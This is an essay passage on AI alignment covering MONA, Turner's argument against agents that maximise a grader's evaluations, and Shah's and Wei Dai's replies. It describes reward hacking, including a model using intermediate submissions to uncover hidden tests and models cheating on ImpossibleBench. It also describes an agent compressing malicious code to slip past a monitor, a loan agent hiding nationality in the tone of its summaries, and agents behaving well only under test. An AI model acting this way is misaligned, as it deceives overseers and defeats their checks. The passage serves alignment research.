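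In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct hacks. Some newer hacks take several steps, as when GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to uncover METR's final tests. Developers can train a model against a monitor that catches such behaviour, but ordinary training may then teach the model to evade the monitor. For example, an agent whose monitor scans outgoing files for malicious code might learn to compress the code first. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress it unless compression looked useful to the overseer.

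### Turner's argument against maximising evaluations

MONA changes what training rewards. In 2022 Alex Turner, who also studied power-seeking in agents that don't maximise, raised a different question: what should the trained agent itself be trying to achieve? He criticised designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor cares only about the score. His argument has five steps, here for designers who want diamonds:

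1. The actor wants high scores, and diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting them.
2. Any grader that people can build will greatly overrate some of the plans available in the real world.
3. The actor therefore has a reason to look for those plans, and gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable.
4. An agent that wants diamonds has no such reason, because fooling its own judgement doesn't produce any.
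5. That agent's values therefore don't have to give the right answer for every possible plan.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about how his mother would evaluate his plans. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans more highly if they involve the gym. Eventually he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard would raise her rating from the usual 8 or 9 to 10 million. These discoveries don't help the first child work hard, so he has no reason to act on them.

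The argument holds even if the actor tampers with nothing, as when the grader is an imaginary Einstein whose opinion the actor only predicts. It also isn't an objection to using a grader during training. Turner thinks that rewards shape an agent's habits of thought without necessarily making it want rewards, so a grader might help produce an agent that wants diamonds.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He expects the same failure when the goal is as simple as planting flowers, and concludes that the difficulty comes from maximising evaluations rather than from the complexity of human values. He also criticises approval-directed agents whose actions can be as rich as a few paragraphs of English, but expects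 the problem to be mild if the set of actions is small.

Turner's last two steps rely on an account of values as many small influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who likes candy may reach for it when they see it, plan to get some when hungry and salivate when they hear the word. They would still like candy if they stopped salivating at the word. An agent that can think about its own thinking would also use its values to decide which plans to consider. If it valued diamonds and predicted that a line of thought would trick it into overestimating its diamonds, it would avoid that line of thought because following it would lead to fewer diamonds.

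### Errors in values held directly

Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, replied that the same difficulty arises elsewhere, because a capable agent's plans are strongly selected for something. Plans selected for an evaluator's opinion may exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Plans selected for values instilled in the agent may exploit the difference between those values and the ones its designers intended. For example, a mother might raise a child to value challenging work, and the child might then take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, designers who mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds during training may produce an agent that wants pictures. If they reward it for making pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with quartz.

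Any agent that plans also has to compare plans. In Turner's own sketch of a diamond-seeking agent, the agent repeatedly generates five changes to its current plan, predicts the results and accepts a change if it scores better on its internal measure of diamonds. Shah asked what would have to change for this program to count as maximising a grader's output. He also imagined an agent running a diamond factory that finds a cheaper process, which leaves some impurities. Even a tiny saving is worth a lot at that scale, so the agent keeps testing how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. In effect, it is searching for borderline cases that fit its own concept of a diamond but that its designers would reject.

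Shah also rejected the demand for a perfect grader, arguing that a grader only has to be good enough that the particular agent it grades can't find its mistakes. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and refuse any upgrade to the agent that didn't also upgrade the grader. Turner doubts that the grader can keep up, because the agent can tailor its plans to the grader's weaknesses. Neither Shah nor Turner offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

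Turner argues that when an agent evaluates its own plans, making a mistake differs from looking for one. He accepts that a child who values hard work might foolishly ask a friend to perform brain surgery to improve his concentration. But the child isn't trying to overrate his own plans, so such errors should stay rare. Turner also argues that small differences in values need not be disastrous. If one fanatic prefers pink diamonds and another prefers white, both will still make diamonds. But he says that a superintelligent agent with bad enough values would kill people.

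The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find a rare flawed one. Suppose one plan in a million contains a flaw that makes the agent rate it far above any sound plan. An agent that considers three plans will almost never find one, but an agent that considers a billion will find about 1,000. If it recognises and discards 99% of them, ten remain, and it will choose one of those. Turner would reply that a thoughtful agent would foresee this and avoid such a search. He says he seldom considers more than three plans himself, because most of the work goes into deciding what to think about.

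Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that people hold their values directly and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner attributes many of the human cases to other people who spread those ideas for their own ends, though Dai thinks a lot of them began with someone sincerely trying to answer a hard question.

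Turner gives a good reason not to build an agent that cares only about its evaluations. His case for the alternative is weaker, because the agent's caution protects its own values, whatever they are. An agent that mistakes quartz for diamond will carefully avoid being fooled about how much quartz it is making. Shah's objection about imperfectly instilled values therefore still applies, and Turner's answer to it depends on training producing a value close enough to the intended one.

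### Wanting to fool an evaluator, and fooling it by accident

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two questions. One is whether an agent wants to exploit its evaluator. The other is whether its search picks out plans that the evaluator overrates, whatever the agent wants.

Selection can exploit errors in a reward model without any motive to do so. Best-of-n sampling, for example, can overoptimise a reward model whose scores the base policy never sees. Agents trained to compete also have weaknesses that ordinary play doesn't reveal. In an interview with AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, Adam Gleave described training simulated players to defeat one particular opponent at games such as sumo wrestling. This was often easy, and the winning behaviour could look silly while exploiting a bug in the opponent. The experiments show that an outside optimiser can find such weaknesses,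 but they don't show that the opponent's own planning would have led it into them.

The risk of exploitation should also depend on how a system uses its evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a main AI system that relies on a flawed helper model. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper's output is its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal has little to do with what the helper reports.

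Evidence about motive is harder to get, because an agent that wants high evaluations and one that has learned a bad habit may behave alike. A mistake in the loan experiment helps to tell them apart. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent gained by mentioning nationality. It still hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, whereas an agent trying to please the monitor would have stated it openly. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned. The hidden code therefore seems to have come from selection for good loan scores, not from a desire to deceive the monitor.

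On some ImpossibleBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could stop and call for a human, which also fits poorly with a single-minded desire for a high score. Researchers could test for such a desire more directly by telling an agent about a flaw in its evaluator that it had never gained from in training, then seeing whether it exploits, ignores or reports the flaw. They could also change the evaluator while keeping the task the same, to see whether the agent's behaviour follows the evaluator or the task. A capable agent might recognise either test and behave well only because it was being tested.

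To test for accidental exploitation, researchers could have an agent generate plans and choose among them by its own judgement, then increase the number of plans while measuring the results independently. On Turner's account, an agent allowed to decide which plans to consider would keep doing well as the number grew. If Shah is right, its results should eventually get worse too, unless its values closely match the intended ones. The independent measure would have to reflect what the designers wanted, because an agent that had confused diamonds with quartz would count every quartz factory as a success.
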